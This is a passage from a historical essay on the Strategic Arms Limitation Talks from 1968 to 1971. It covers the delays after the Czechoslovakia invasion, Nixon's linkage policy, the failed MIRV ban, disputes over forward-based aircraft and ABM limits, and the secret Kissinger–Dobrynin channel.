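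Later that month, Rusk and Clifford advised Johnson to go ahead. Clifford warned that Nixon's people might not be ready for a year. According to the disarmament agency's history, Johnson wrote in his memoirs that he invited Nixon to come with him to a summit. Nixon declined but tentatively chose the diplomat Robert Murphy to represent him. Thompson discussed the December plan with Gromyko in Moscow but got no firm answer.

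By 11 December, according to the State Department, the White House had cooled on the idea of a summit, and Nixon had let Moscow know that he "seriously objected" to it. A week later Kissinger told a Soviet embassy official that a summit before the inauguration could only be propaganda to embarrass the new administration. The disarmament agency's history says the Soviet leaders lost interest because they preferred to deal with Nixon. The two explanations are compatible. Johnson had six weeks left in office and Nixon had at least four years, so the Soviet leaders had little reason to offend Nixon by holding a meeting whose results he could ignore.

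### Nixon makes the talks wait

On 20 January 1969, the day of Nixon's inauguration, a Soviet spokesman told a press conference that Moscow was ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons. White House staff interpreted this as pressure for early talks, according to a declassified memorandum in the State Department's *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970* (2006).

Nixon believed he could get something in return for agreeing to strategic arms talks. Five days after taking office, he told his National Security Council that he needed Moscow's help to change North Vietnam's policy, and that the talks were "certainly the carrot". Kissinger had already told the Soviet embassy on 2 January that the new administration wanted more progress in Vietnam and the Middle East before committing itself. At Glassboro, Kosygin had set this condition.

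Nixon explained his view of linkage in a letter to William Rogers, his secretary of state, on 4 February 1969. He did not think cooperation in one place could last long alongside confrontation in another, and he worried that Moscow would use arms talks as a safety valve while refusing to compromise elsewhere. One of his examples was Czechoslovakia, which the Soviet Union had invaded while arranging a summit. Nixon also wrote that good timing might require "delay beyond that required for our review of the technical issues". In public, he wanted to keep open the possibility that there would be no talks.

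Nixon was milder with Dobrynin. At their first meeting, on 17 February, he said that the talks did not have to wait for larger political issues to be settled, but that the two countries should try to calm the conflicts in Vietnam and the Middle East at the same time. Asked about timing, he said that his administration had to examine the whole subject first, probably after he got back from Europe. His staff had prepared this answer. In January, a briefing paper by Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council staff had recommended telling Moscow that a review and consultations with allies required some delay. Both reasons were genuine, but they also let Nixon hold back without openly setting conditions.

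Thompson had warned Nixon ten days earlier against demanding political concessions in return for starting the talks, which he thought might have the opposite effect. Yuri Tcherniakov, who was running the Soviet embassy in Dobrynin's absence, gave some support to this view. He told one of Nixon's assistants that his government was highly sensitive to any hint of "blackmail", by which he meant making one subject a condition for another, but that he expected it to accept simultaneous talks on missiles, Vietnam, Europe and the Middle East.

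The note Dobrynin brought to the February meeting repeated the principles Moscow had discussed with Johnson, including equal security. NATO governments had complained that the draft statement of these principles implied a Soviet-American "condominium", or shared rule over everyone else, and on 23 January the new administration had told them it was reconsidering the whole idea. But the allies did want negotiations to begin, and European leaders told Nixon so during his trip.

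### The review and the June offer

On 6 March, shortly after returning from Europe, Nixon ordered a study of the American position, titled National Security Study Memorandum 28 (NSSM-28). Gerard Smith, the new head of the disarmament agency, led the work, with representatives of the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the White House. They finished their report on 16 May, and Smith sent it to Kissinger on 30 May, with an annex on safeguards still to come.

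The report was much broader than Johnson's proposal. It examined thirteen issues one by one, including the number of ICBM launchers, MIRVs, bombers and a halt to some weapons tests, and then combined possible limits into alternative packages. One of these, Option III, closely resembled Johnson's proposal.

The working group expected the two countries to have about the same number of operational ICBM launchers by the end of June 1969, and the Soviet Union to be building at least 228 more. On the report's assumptions, a nuclear war in 1970 would kill at least 100 million people in each country, whoever struck first. The working group called this fairly stable because neither government would gain much by attacking first. It was more worried about new weapons that might let one side escape most of the retaliation.

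As a new president, Nixon had good reason to review all this before negotiating. He had also just decided to replace Sentinel with Safeguard, an ABM system meant mainly to protect American missiles and bombers. But he waited 45 days after taking office to order the study, NSSM-28, which then took 85 days to produce a set of options. Johnson's committee had reached an approved position only 51 days after it was created, though it had started from an existing draft and NSSM-28 was supposed to offer choices, so the comparison is a little unfair to Nixon's officials.

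By spring Soviet diplomats were careful not to look eager. Thompson's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1969) describes an after-dinner talk in early May at which Dobrynin said that speculation about the talks had disturbed the Soviet leaders, who had told him more than a month earlier to stop raising the subject. Thompson, acting on instructions, replied that he hoped the two governments could soon discuss a date and place. According to a State Department source note, Kissinger pointed out to Nixon that Thompson had said this before the President had decided how to proceed. At least part of the American government wanted to move faster than the White House did.

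Nixon finally authorised an offer in June. On the 11th, Rogers told Dobrynin that the United States could begin on 30 or 31 July. According to his report to Nixon, printed by the State Department, Rogers was flexible about the site but preferred somewhere other than Geneva, possibly Vienna or Helsinki.

The offer and the completed study were only 12 days apart, so the review seems to have determined the timing more than linkage did. Neither the Vietnam War nor the Middle East conflict was settled by then, but talks on both were under way, which may have been all that Nixon needed. Kissinger (1969) reports in *Memorandum of Conversation with Ambassador Dobrynin June 11 1969* that Dobrynin admired Washington's sequence of opening discussions on the Middle East, then on Vietnam, and then offering the missile talks. This may have been flattery, and Kissinger had good reason to repeat it to Nixon,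 but it does show that Dobrynin had noticed the order.

### Moscow's turn to wait

Dobrynin was about to leave for consultations in Moscow when he received the offer, so his government could have answered it within weeks. The proposed date passed without a reply. On 20 October Dobrynin told Nixon that the Soviet Union would begin the talks in Helsinki on 17 November, and the two governments announced this five days later.

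Moscow's reasons for waiting are less clear than Nixon's. Soviet and Chinese troops had been fighting on their border since March, and the Soviet leadership may have had little time for anything else. Dobrynin's remarks in May suggest that Soviet leaders also did not want to seem desperate for talks that Nixon was treating as a favour. They lost nothing militarily by waiting, since their ICBM force was still growing and the American one was not. These reasons are all inferred, but the wait is evidence against Nixon's assumption that Moscow wanted the talks badly enough to make concessions for them.

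The Americans were not entirely ready either. Kissinger set up a Verification Panel only in July, to study whether the United States could detect violations of an agreement. The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* from that summer record that Gerard Smith was still describing a range of options, and that Kissinger doubted the full National Security Council would discuss the subject before Nixon's next trip. The preparatory documents in the State Department's *SALT I, 1969–1972* run until 12 November, five days before the talks opened. If Moscow had accepted the July date, the American delegation would probably have arrived with very limited instructions.

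### Where the 454 days went

The simplest way to divide the period is by what had to happen next before talks could begin.

| Period | Days | What held up the talks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 1968 – 20 January 1969 | 153 | The invasion, then the election and Nixon's opposition to a summit |
| 20 January – 11 June 1969 | 142 | Nixon's review and linkage |
| 11 June – 20 October 1969 | 131 | No Soviet answer |
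| 20 October – 17 November 1969 | 28 | Final preparations |
| Total | 454 | |

These figures need adjusting before they can be used to assign responsibility for the delay. Kosygin had proposed starting on 30 September, so the first 41 days would have passed even without the invasion, which leaves a delay of 413 days. The election divides the first period into 77 days before it and 76 after. The main obstacle was the reaction to Czechoslovakia until the election, and increasingly Nixon after it.

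The length of the third period also overstates the Soviet share of the delay, because Rogers had offered to start the talks 49 days after his proposal. If Moscow had accepted at once, they would have begun on 30 July at the earliest, so its silence delayed them by about 110 days, including the final four weeks of preparation.

The 142 days in the middle are the hardest to divide between political delay and ordinary preparation. Nixon ordered the study after 45 days, officials took 85 days to write it, and he acted on it 12 days later. Linkage probably accounts for some of the first 45 days, although a new administration would have needed part of that time anyway. The letter to Rogers proves that Nixon was willing to delay for political reasons, but not that he delayed much longer than the review required.

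### How much the invasion cost

There is a good case that the invasion delayed the talks only briefly. Johnson's officials were asking about a summit again within three weeks, and Moscow had accepted their principles before the end of the year. In January Sonnenfeldt wrote that American gestures of protest over Czechoslovakia had probably outlived their purpose. When Nixon then made Moscow wait, he talked mainly about Vietnam and the Middle East. On this view, the invasion delayed the talks by at most 112 days, from 30 September until Nixon took office, and later decisions in Washington and Moscow caused the other 301 days of delay.

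The opposing view is that those 112 days were decisive because they were Johnson's last chance to open talks. Without the invasion, delegations would have met in Geneva five weeks before the election. Nixon would have inherited a negotiation in progress, and breaking it off in public would have been much harder than declining to start one. There would also have been no American offer for Moscow to leave unanswered in the summer of 1969. On this view, the invasion was responsible for the whole 413-day delay.

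The second view seems right about the opening of the talks. A date, a place and an American position would have been ready, and nothing else in the record looks likely to have stopped the delegations from meeting. But that view probably exaggerates the invasion's effect on the agreements. Johnson's delegation would have had 16 weeks at most, with a proposal that Moscow was likely to dispute, and Nixon would surely have reviewed American policy even if delegations were already meeting in Geneva. If he had suspended the talks for the same 142 days, the invasion would have taken away 271 days of possible negotiation, many of them under a president who was about to leave office.

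## November 1969 to December 1970: the first three rounds and the deadlock

The delegations that met in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 had no agreed proposal to work from. Over the next thirteen months they held three rounds of talks. They came close to agreeing on ABMs in the second round but could not agree on which offensive weapons to count. By December 1970 the Soviet Union wanted to leave offensive weapons for later and sign an agreement on ABMs alone.

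### How the delegation talks worked

The first round, in Helsinki, ended on 22 December 1969. The second took place in Vienna from mid-April to mid-August 1970, and the third in Helsinki from 2 November to 18 December. Changing cities was a burden, and according to Russian Life, this was why the two governments held the next series of talks, SALT II, only in Geneva. They also agreed to keep the talks private so that the delegates could speak frankly.

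Gerard Smith's delegation included people from most of the agencies with a stake in the result. Paul Nitze represented the Defense Department, Llewellyn Thompson the State Department and General Royal Allison the Joint Chiefs. According to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on Nitze's career, Nitze wanted to limit the growth of nuclear forces, while Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal as part of their wider policy of détente.

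Nixon set the American position through National Security Decision Memoranda, short written orders to the agencies, and the delegates could not change it. The Nixon Library's *Background and Purpose* lists seventeen memoranda about the arms talks up to the signing in Moscow, seven of them dated before the end of 1970. The Verification Panel in Washington, chaired by Kissinger, did most of the preparatory work. It soon became the main forum for every technical question in the talks, not just verification, and the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the American documents records nearly fifty meetings by October 1972. Smith, Nitze and Allison attended when they were at home, so they had a say in the instructions they would later carry out.

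When the American negotiators were abroad, they had to wait for instructions from Washington. On 20 May 1970 Smith cabled from Vienna to ask for more freedom to explore how the Soviet delegation would react to changes in the American position. Kissinger called a panel meeting to discuss the request. Nixon's next instructions are dated 9 July, 50 days after the cable, and the delegation presented the resulting proposal on 4 August, 76 days after the cable. Smith also wrote to Nixon privately, but this was not much faster, and Nixon saw his letter of 6 May on 21 May.

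Vladimir Semenov, a deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet delegation, and he too had to refer decisions to Moscow. The delegation included diplomats, weapons specialists and senior officers such as General Nikolai Ogarkov. The Soviet military kept most information about its weapons from the diplomats. Early in the talks, Ogarkov asked an American delegate not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of Soviet civilians. Soviet delegates generally used American names and figures for Soviet missiles. Semenov may not have known which of these figures were right, and this must have made it hard for him to bargain over numbers.

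### Helsinki, November and December 1969

Neither government committed itself to a position in the first round. The main surprise was the Soviet delegation's concern about missile defence. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) describes a January 1970 report in which Kissinger told Nixon that Semenov had worried aloud that ABM systems were destabilising, and that his delegation was concerned about Safeguard, the American system. Semenov's argument was close to the one that had so offended Kosygin at Glassboro.

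Kissinger did not realise how far Soviet thinking had moved. He told Nixon that Moscow most likely wanted a limited system that could stop an attack by a third country, and Nixon wrote beside this, "This is what they will insist on." The CIA offered a reason for the change that August, when it found that the Soviet Union had greatly reduced its plans for defending Moscow, probably because it recognised that a determined attacker could beat the system. An attacker could send more warheads at once than the defences could handle, or keep firing until the interceptors ran out.

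According to Time's *SMILES AND SUSPICION AT SALT*, the Soviet delegation rejected inspectors on Soviet territory, whom Moscow regarded as spies, and said that satellites could track missiles well enough. Satellites could photograph silos precisely, but they could not show how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone.

### The proposals of April 1970

Nixon chose his first real negotiating position in about two weeks. On 27 March 1970, two days after a National Security Council meeting, Kissinger (1970) told the Verification Panel in *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* to prepare four options by 8 April. Nixon issued his instructions to the delegation on 10 April.

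| Option | ABM systems | MIRVs |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Safeguard level | Allowed |
| Comprehensive I | None, or capitals only | Allowed |
| Comprehensive II | None, or capitals only | Banned |
| Reductions | Not specified in the memorandum | Allowed |

Safeguard could have grown to twelve sites, so the limited option would have barely restricted American defences. The delegation presented the MIRV ban and the reductions at Vienna and held back the other two options.

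The version with a MIRV ban would have capped ICBM and SLBM launchers at 1,710 for each country, exactly the number the United States had. By SIPRI's count the Soviet Union had 1,722 in mid-1970, including those under construction, so the cap would have stopped the Soviet buildup almost where it stood. The other proposal would have reduced each country's launchers from 1,710 to 1,000, by 100 a year.

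The Soviet delegation presented its own proposals at about the same time, and by 21 April Helmut Sonnenfeldt had analysed them for Kissinger. The proposals were mostly principles without numbers. The most important was a definition of strategic weapons that included American aircraft based near the Soviet Union. They also included a ban on MIRVs that differed from the American one.

At the end of April, Nixon sent American troops into Cambodia. Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet adviser close to Brezhnev, told Kissinger that Moscow would not break off the talks, but might have to if the bombing continued. Two days later Semenov harshly criticised both American proposals. Smith (1970), in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation*, told Nixon that this criticism was the least one could expect after Cambodia, and otherwise a standard tactic at this stage. He thought Moscow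 must have been tempted to suspend the talks, and took its decision to continue as evidence that it was serious. In 1968 the invasion of Czechoslovakia had stopped the talks before they began. Cambodia is only one case, and the circumstances were different, but it suggests that negotiations already in progress were harder to stop.

Semenov also wanted the two governments to agree on how to handle an accidental launch or a "provocative attack" by a third country. His only concrete suggestion was to restrict where missile submarines could patrol. The Americans were wary, because a promise to act together against a third country would look like an alliance against China. That autumn the Verification Panel allowed the delegation to discuss exchanging information about accidents and unidentified objects, but not cooperating against an attack.

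### The failure to ban MIRVs

The United States first flight-tested both of its MIRV missiles, Minuteman III and Poseidon, on 16 August 1968. The Soviet Union had not tested a true MIRV when the delegations discussed a ban in 1970. It had tested a version of the SS-9, its largest ICBM, with three warheads, and American analysts argued over whether the warheads could be aimed at separate targets.

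Banning flight tests was the best way to stop MIRVs. A government can build warheads in a factory and fit them under a nose cone unseen, but a long-range missile test is harder to hide because the other side's radars and other sensors can track the warheads as they separate and fall. A country would also be reluctant to rely on a MIRV it had never tested.

Even a test ban was hard to write, because the last stage of a MIRV missile manoeuvres in space and releases its warheads one after another, and a rocket carrying several satellites may do something very similar. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting of the Verification Group Principals* (1969), a memorandum from the agency that ran American spy satellites, records that a panel on MIRVs could not find a definition that banned the tests and still allowed the satellites to operate. This was awkward because those satellites were also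 the means of checking an agreement. Elliot Richardson of the State Department was unhappy with the panel's result and said he would try to write a definition himself.

The two governments' proposals in 1970 were close to being opposites.

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment on missiles | Banned | Banned |
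| Checking | Included on-site inspection | No on-site inspection |

Under the American proposal, the United States could have manufactured and stored thousands of MIRV warheads, while the Soviet Union could not have tested any. If the agreement had then collapsed, American crews could have started installing the stored warheads while Soviet engineers were preparing their first tests. Moscow would also have had to admit inspectors, which it had always refused to do.

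The United States had no reason to accept the Soviet proposal either. The proposal would have let the Soviet Union catch up in testing, and the United States would have had no way to check the ban on production. A country that had finished its tests could have made the warheads secretly and put them on missiles, where satellites could not see them.

A fairly obvious compromise was to ban the testing, production and deployment of MIRVs. A member of the American delegation, interviewed by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, said that the delegates asked for permission to add a production ban to their proposal without dropping inspection or anything else, but the White House refused. He also said that senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have accepted a test ban, even though the United States had already tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not.

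Kissinger believed that the Soviet leadership was not ready for a MIRV ban. The delegate answered that Kissinger could not have been very sure, or he would have let the delegation find out. This is a good reply, but it does not show that Moscow would have agreed. The Soviet officials were giving their opinion of what their government would have done, and the request kept the demand for inspectors. Adding a production ban would have removed the most unfair part of the American proposal, but Moscow would still have had strong reasons to reject it.

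The demand for inspectors is hard to justify on technical grounds alone. If a test ban was the real means of control, as the delegate argued, radars and satellites could have done most of the checking. Inspectors might have caught a country putting untested warheads on its missiles, but that was a much smaller danger than a secret deployment after years of testing.

Evidence also suggests that the White House wanted MIRVs for their own sake. Burr describes a May 1969 memorandum in which Kissinger warned Nixon that a ban would weaken American retaliation after a Soviet first strike by leaving fewer warheads available. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a study of the decision published by the Wilson Center, places supporters of a ban in the State Department and opponents in the White House and the Pentagon. Kissinger may well have sincerely doubted Soviet intentions, but he had little reason to test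 them because he was not keen on a ban.

In August 1970 the United States presented a new proposal without any limit on MIRVs, and the first Minuteman IIIs went on alert the same month. The negotiators never returned to a MIRV ban during SALT I. The absence of a ban suited Washington for a few years. The Department of Defense's official history *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* attributes the higher Soviet launcher ceilings in the final agreement partly to the American lead in warheads and MIRVs. But the lead was temporary, and *Diverting the Arms Race* argues that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would develop its own MIRVs. Soviet ICBMs could lift much heavier payloads, so they could eventually carry more warheads too.

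### Would talks in 1968 have stopped MIRVs?

One could read Adrian Fisher's warning about MIRV tests in October 1968 as evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union could have banned MIRVs if they had started talking that autumn.

The technical argument for this is strong. On 30 September 1968, the date Kosygin suggested, the United States had been testing MIRVs for 45 days. It had been testing them for fifteen months when the talks actually opened, and for twenty months when the delegations presented their proposals in Vienna. An early test ban would have left both countries without a proven MIRV. The American lead would have been small, and there would have been much less reason to store warheads that might not work.

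Johnson's position did not limit MIRVs and let MIRV tests go ahead. His officials had a serious military reason for this. MIRVs were meant to overcome missile defences, and in 1968 nobody knew whether Moscow would accept limits on those defences. Johnson would probably have needed an ABM agreement before or alongside any limit on MIRVs, and he had only sixteen weeks to negotiate both.

The Defense Department expected the Soviet delegation to raise the subject itself, and a public Soviet offer could have made it embarrassing for Johnson to continue the tests. But the offer Moscow made in 1970 exempted testing, and in 1968, when it was even further behind, Moscow would have had at least as much reason to exempt it.

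Nixon could also have suspended the tests at any time in 1969, with or without formal talks, but he chose not to. So the claim seems mostly wrong. An earlier start would have made a ban easier to design and fairer to Moscow, but two American administrations in a row preferred to have the weapon.

### Which weapons counted as strategic

The proposal that Smith's delegation presented on 4 August 1970 was simpler than the ones from April. It allowed each country a total of 1,900 ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers. Of these, at most 1,710 could be missile launchers, including at most 250 for very large missiles such as the SS-9. Garrity and Mahan explain that Washington worried about these large missiles because their huge payload might one day threaten American missiles even in hardened silos. The proposal would also have either restricted ABMs to the capitals or banned them.

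Dropping the MIRV ban removed the need for the most intrusive inspections. But the proposal did not include forward-based systems, and the Soviet delegation would not accept equal totals that excluded them.

Moscow argued that a weapon was strategic if it could hit the other country's territory, as American forward-based aircraft could. The several hundred Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles aimed at Western Europe could not reach the United States, so this definition excluded them. The Soviet delegation wanted the United States to withdraw its forward-based systems or accept a lower ceiling on other weapons as compensation.

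The American delegation defined strategic weapons by their range. Heavy bombers and long-range missiles could cross from one country to the other, and most forward-based aircraft could not. The United States had deployed these aircraft to defend its allies, partly against the Soviet missiles that Moscow wanted to leave out. It would also have needed many of the aircraft in a non-nuclear war.

If the United States had counted 500 forward-based aircraft under the August ceiling of 1,900, it would have had room for only 1,400 long-range missiles and bombers, against 1,900 for the Soviet Union. That would have looked very bad in Washington. If neither side had counted its shorter-range weapons, the United States would have had 1,900 long-range missiles and bombers plus the 500 aircraft, while the Soviet Union would have had only 1,900 weapons that could reach the United States. Moscow would have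 disliked that just as much. Deep cuts would have made the imbalance worse, because 500 aircraft matter more when each country has only 1,000 missiles. This may be one reason the American offer of reductions attracted so little Soviet interest.

The Soviet definition was convenient for Moscow but defensible. A bomb from a fighter-bomber would do the same damage to Kiev as one from a B-52. In 1968 the two governments had also discussed an agreement that would assure both sides equal security, which Moscow could reasonably take to include weapons at its borders. The American objection was stronger on practical grounds. Washington could not easily trade away aircraft that protected West Germany in talks that West Germany was not part of. If aircraft in Europe counted because of what they could hit, the allies would also have asked why the Soviet missiles aimed at them did not count.

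Washington was slow to decide what to do about this. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting* from the autumn of 1970 show that the panel ordered a paper on forward-based aircraft, due within a week, several months after the Soviet delegation had raised them in Vienna. At another meeting that autumn, the panel agreed on further study. It had also decided that the Soviet Union should move next, by responding to the August proposal or presenting its own.

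### No ABMs, or ABMs around the capitals

The two delegations had much less trouble with ABMs. In April the United States offered to let each country defend only its capital, which American officials called the National Command Authority or NCA option. The Soviet delegation showed interest within days. By 28 April Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, was writing to Kissinger about the consequences.

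Laird was concerned about Congress, which the administration was asking to pay for Safeguard sites around missile fields in North Dakota and Montana. In August 1969 the Senate had split evenly over the system, and Vice President Spiro Agnew had broken the tie. The proposal in Vienna would have banned those sites and allowed one in Washington, which the administration had not asked Congress to fund. If senators learned that the Soviets were satisfied with such a small system, they would have less reason to vote for a bigger one. Laird and Sonnenfeldt worried that the news would leak, and it eventually did.

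It is not clear why Nixon and Kissinger made an offer that undercut their own programme. They may have liked the idea itself. In January 1970 Walter Slocombe of Kissinger's staff had argued that a Washington site could stop a small attack and, in a larger one, give the president more time to decide and to move to safety. Others in the government thought the site would be very expensive and of little military use. Or, as Burr suggests, they may have expected Moscow to refuse, and Soviet insistence on a larger system would have strengthened their case for Safeguard in Congress. Nixon's note in January about what the Soviets would "insist on" fits this explanation, but Burr calls the origin of the offer murky.

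The American proposals also offered a complete ban as an alternative. A ban would have been simpler and more equal in practice, because Moscow already had a system and Washington did not. It would have left no interceptors or guidance radars that a country could expand into a larger defence. But the Soviet Union would have had to dismantle a system it had spent years building. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a ban was probably not in the American interest, because without defences more Soviet missiles would get through in retaliation for an American first strike. He thought this might weaken a president's nerve in a crisis.

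Sonnenfeldt expected Moscow to back away from capital-only defences before long. Instead, the Soviet delegation strongly reaffirmed its acceptance in August.

Even this small system raised many technical questions. According to the Office of the Historian, the Verification Panel asked the CIA that autumn to map what each capital's defences would protect and to analyse whether the permitted zone should be 100 or 200 kilometres. A larger zone would let interceptors protect more than the city. The panel also discussed which American radars would be equivalent to Hen House, a type of large Soviet radar that could detect incoming missiles. Limits on interceptors would be less effective if a country could build the radars for a national defence first and add the interceptors later.

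The panel also found that the American proposal had left out a ban on producing mobile ABM systems. It agreed that this was a mistake, but decided not to mention it until the Soviet Union had replied. Upgraded Soviet anti-aircraft missiles also remained a concern. These problems were difficult, but they concerned drafting and definition, while the disagreement over forward-based systems was about what each country was entitled to have.

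### The Soviet offer of December 1970

In Helsinki in December, Moscow formally proposed an agreement on ABMs alone, leaving offensive weapons for later. Dobrynin had discussed a similar agreement with Kissinger in June. The Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* describes a memorandum, forwarded to Nixon that month, in which Kissinger wrote that the Soviet idea of a limited agreement was to restrict ABMs to defence against attacks by third countries.

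Kissinger had encouraged this. Early in 1970 he secretly told Dobrynin that the United States might consider a limited agreement, while Smith's delegation was preparing to negotiate a comprehensive one. Burr thinks this could only have undermined the delegation. Soviet leaders who expected Nixon to settle for less would have had little reason to make concessions on offensive weapons in Vienna. But the dispute over forward-based systems was serious enough to cause a deadlock on its own.

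Some American officials wanted to accept the December offer. Like McNamara, they expected strict limits on ABMs to remove much of the pressure to build offensive missiles. An ABM agreement was also available, and waiting for a comprehensive agreement could mean getting no agreement.

Nixon and Kissinger thought Safeguard was the main thing they had to trade for limits on Soviet missiles. The United States was no longer building new launchers, so it could not offer to stop building them. If it gave up Safeguard in a separate agreement, Moscow could finish the missiles it was building and negotiate about them later or not at all.

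Later events mostly support Nixon. ABM limits did not automatically slow offensive programmes, as the American MIRV programme showed after 1972. The danger from new Soviet ICBMs was perhaps smaller than it looked, since by SIPRI's count their number barely rose in the year after mid-1970. But the Soviet submarine force kept growing, and Nixon could not have known in December how long the pause in ICBM growth would last.

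Nixon's bargaining position was also getting weaker. Soviet leaders could read about the votes in Congress, and every cut to Safeguard reduced what the United States had to offer. So Nixon had good reason to insist on linking limits on offensive and defensive weapons, but also to reach an agreement soon.

The third round ended on 18 December without an agreement. The American delegation's instructions for the fourth round, paraphrased in the National Reconnaissance Office's *NSDM 102* (1971), still treated the August proposal as valid and ruled out a separate ABM agreement. When Nixon issued them in March 1971, Kissinger had been secretly discussing a compromise with Dobrynin for two months.

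## January to May 1971: the secret Kissinger–Dobrynin talks

On 9 January 1971, at the Soviet embassy in Washington, Kissinger tried to break the deadlock by telling Dobrynin that the United States would sign an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union did not start building any more ICBM launchers. The two men took 131 days to turn this offer into a joint announcement. Gerard Smith's delegation was negotiating on the same subject in Vienna for about half of that time, but Smith learned of the offer only the day before the announcement.

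### Why the White House took over

The Safeguard ABM system, Nixon's main bargaining chip, was losing its value. According to Burr, Helmut Sonnenfeldt and Wayne Smith of Kissinger's staff wrote a gloomy paper three days after the embassy meeting. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Congress would pay for ABM defences of whole regions, and saw a risk that it would cancel Safeguard altogether. The military case was also weak. Against the worst Soviet threat they could foresee for 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defence at all. They still wanted to continue with Safeguard because Moscow might give something in exchange for it.

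Nixon also had to keep Safeguard's supporters happy. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who had fought for the system, telephoned in March to warn against giving up the missile-field sites for a defence of Washington. In the State Department's taped *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger says Jackson threatened that he would "never forgive us".

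Nixon wanted a summit too. He was facing a difficult re-election campaign, and large protests against the Vietnam War were due in the spring. In the State Department's *Conversation Between President Nixon and the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, taped on 16 March, Kissinger argued that a summit would be useful even with a "half-baked SALT agreement", because critics could hardly attack a president who was preparing for one, and this would give Nixon a few months of quiet. Nixon doubted that SALT would matter much politically, but by May he was telling his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, that it was enormously important.

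Kissinger could also bargain over Berlin. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were negotiating over the status of the divided city and access to it. The West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, had signed treaties with the Soviet Union and Poland, but as Kissinger explains in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, the West German parliament would not ratify them without a Berlin agreement, which required American consent. Kissinger was prepared to stall the Berlin talks to get movement on SALT, even at the risk of bringing down Brandt's government. According to a memoir by his aide William Hyland, quoted in the State Department's *A Key Point in Our Relationship*, Kissinger made plans in California in early January to bring Berlin into his private talks with Dobrynin, try for a breakthrough on SALT, and signal to China at the same time.

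Although none of this required it, Nixon and Kissinger deceived the American delegation because they feared leaks, thought poorly of Smith, and wanted the credit. Garrity and Mahan found Nixon worrying on the tapes that Smith and Secretary of State William Rogers would take the credit from him.

### The offer of 9 January

Dobrynin had orders to return to Moscow but delayed his departure by a day to see Kissinger. According to Kissinger's record of the meeting, they discussed Berlin and then SALT, and he proposed that on both issues he and Dobrynin look for an understanding in private and then pass it to the official negotiators. On SALT, Kissinger said Nixon would accept an ABM agreement if the two countries kept working on limits for offensive weapons and started no new land-based missiles in the meantime. Kissinger hoped to settle the main issues in February, so that Nixon and Kosygin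 could exchange letters before the delegations met again in March.

A temporary freeze avoided the dispute over forward-based systems that had blocked the talks in 1970. Because a freeze left each country with what it already had, negotiators could apply it to one type of launcher and postpone the argument about everything else. The United States would have to accept a Soviet lead in ICBMs for the time being and give up on a comprehensive agreement.

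Kissinger added that submarines might need "some special provision", which he would leave to detailed negotiations. When Dobrynin asked what he had in mind, Kissinger said he had no proposal and had mentioned submarines only so that Dobrynin would not feel misled if the Americans raised them later.

Kissinger and Dobrynin met without note-takers, and even the American records of this meeting differ. In the full version, the freeze lasts as long as the negotiations. In the extract on SALT that Kissinger's staff made from it, the freeze lasts until there is a formal agreement on offensive weapons. If the talks had broken down, Moscow could have started building new missiles again under the full version but not under the extract.

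Dobrynin returned on 23 January with what he called considerable sympathy for the approach and some questions. He asked whether the freeze covered the quality of missiles as well as their number. Kissinger said it covered only the number, because nobody could verify a freeze on quality. That left both countries free to install MIRVs. Asked which ABM agreement he meant, Kissinger said he was open to a ban, to defences of the two capitals, or to three sites for the United States and the one at Moscow for the Soviet Union. Dobrynin reported that Soviet political leaders found defending the capitals the easiest option, while the military had begun to study the three-site idea sympathetically.

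Dobrynin described forward-based aircraft as the major problem. Kissinger suggested a tacit arrangement under which the United States would not use such aircraft to upset the balance, but he refused any limit on carriers. Dobrynin then set out Moscow's tentative plan, in which he and Kissinger would prepare the SALT agreement for a summit and the delegations in Vienna could conclude an agreement on accidental war to show progress.

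Four days later, Kissinger told Smith that Nixon was interested in announcing in early March that the United States had offered to ban ABMs. Smith thought the timing was good. He did not know that Kissinger had just discussed two alternatives to a ban with the Soviet ambassador.

On 28 January Kissinger went along, more or less casually by Burr's account, with Dobrynin's wish to leave SLBMs out of the freeze. The conversation later became notorious among the negotiators. On 4 and 10 February Dobrynin confirmed that the Politburo accepted in principle that an ABM agreement would be coupled with an offensive freeze, though it still preferred an agreement on ABMs alone. The 10 February conversation took place over dinner, two days after South Vietnamese troops invaded Laos with American air support. In his record of it, quoted by the State Department, Kissinger described the mood as one of "extreme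 cordiality".

### The draft letters

The next task was to put the understanding into a letter from Nixon to Kosygin. The drafts became shorter and vaguer as the two sides exchanged them. In March, Kissinger explained each draft to Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*.

| Date | Text | ABM systems | Offensive freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February | American | Three Safeguard sites; Moscow | ICBM launchers: no new starts after 1 April 1971, no completions after 1 January 1972 |
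| 12 March | Soviet | The two capitals, agreed in 1971 | Strategic offensive weapons, for discussion after the ABM agreement |
| 15 March | Soviet | Not specified | None |
| 15 March | American | For the delegations to negotiate | All strategic missile launchers, including those on submarines, from a date to be agreed |
| 16 March | Joint | For the delegations to negotiate | "Strategic offensive weapons", at the level of a date to be agreed |

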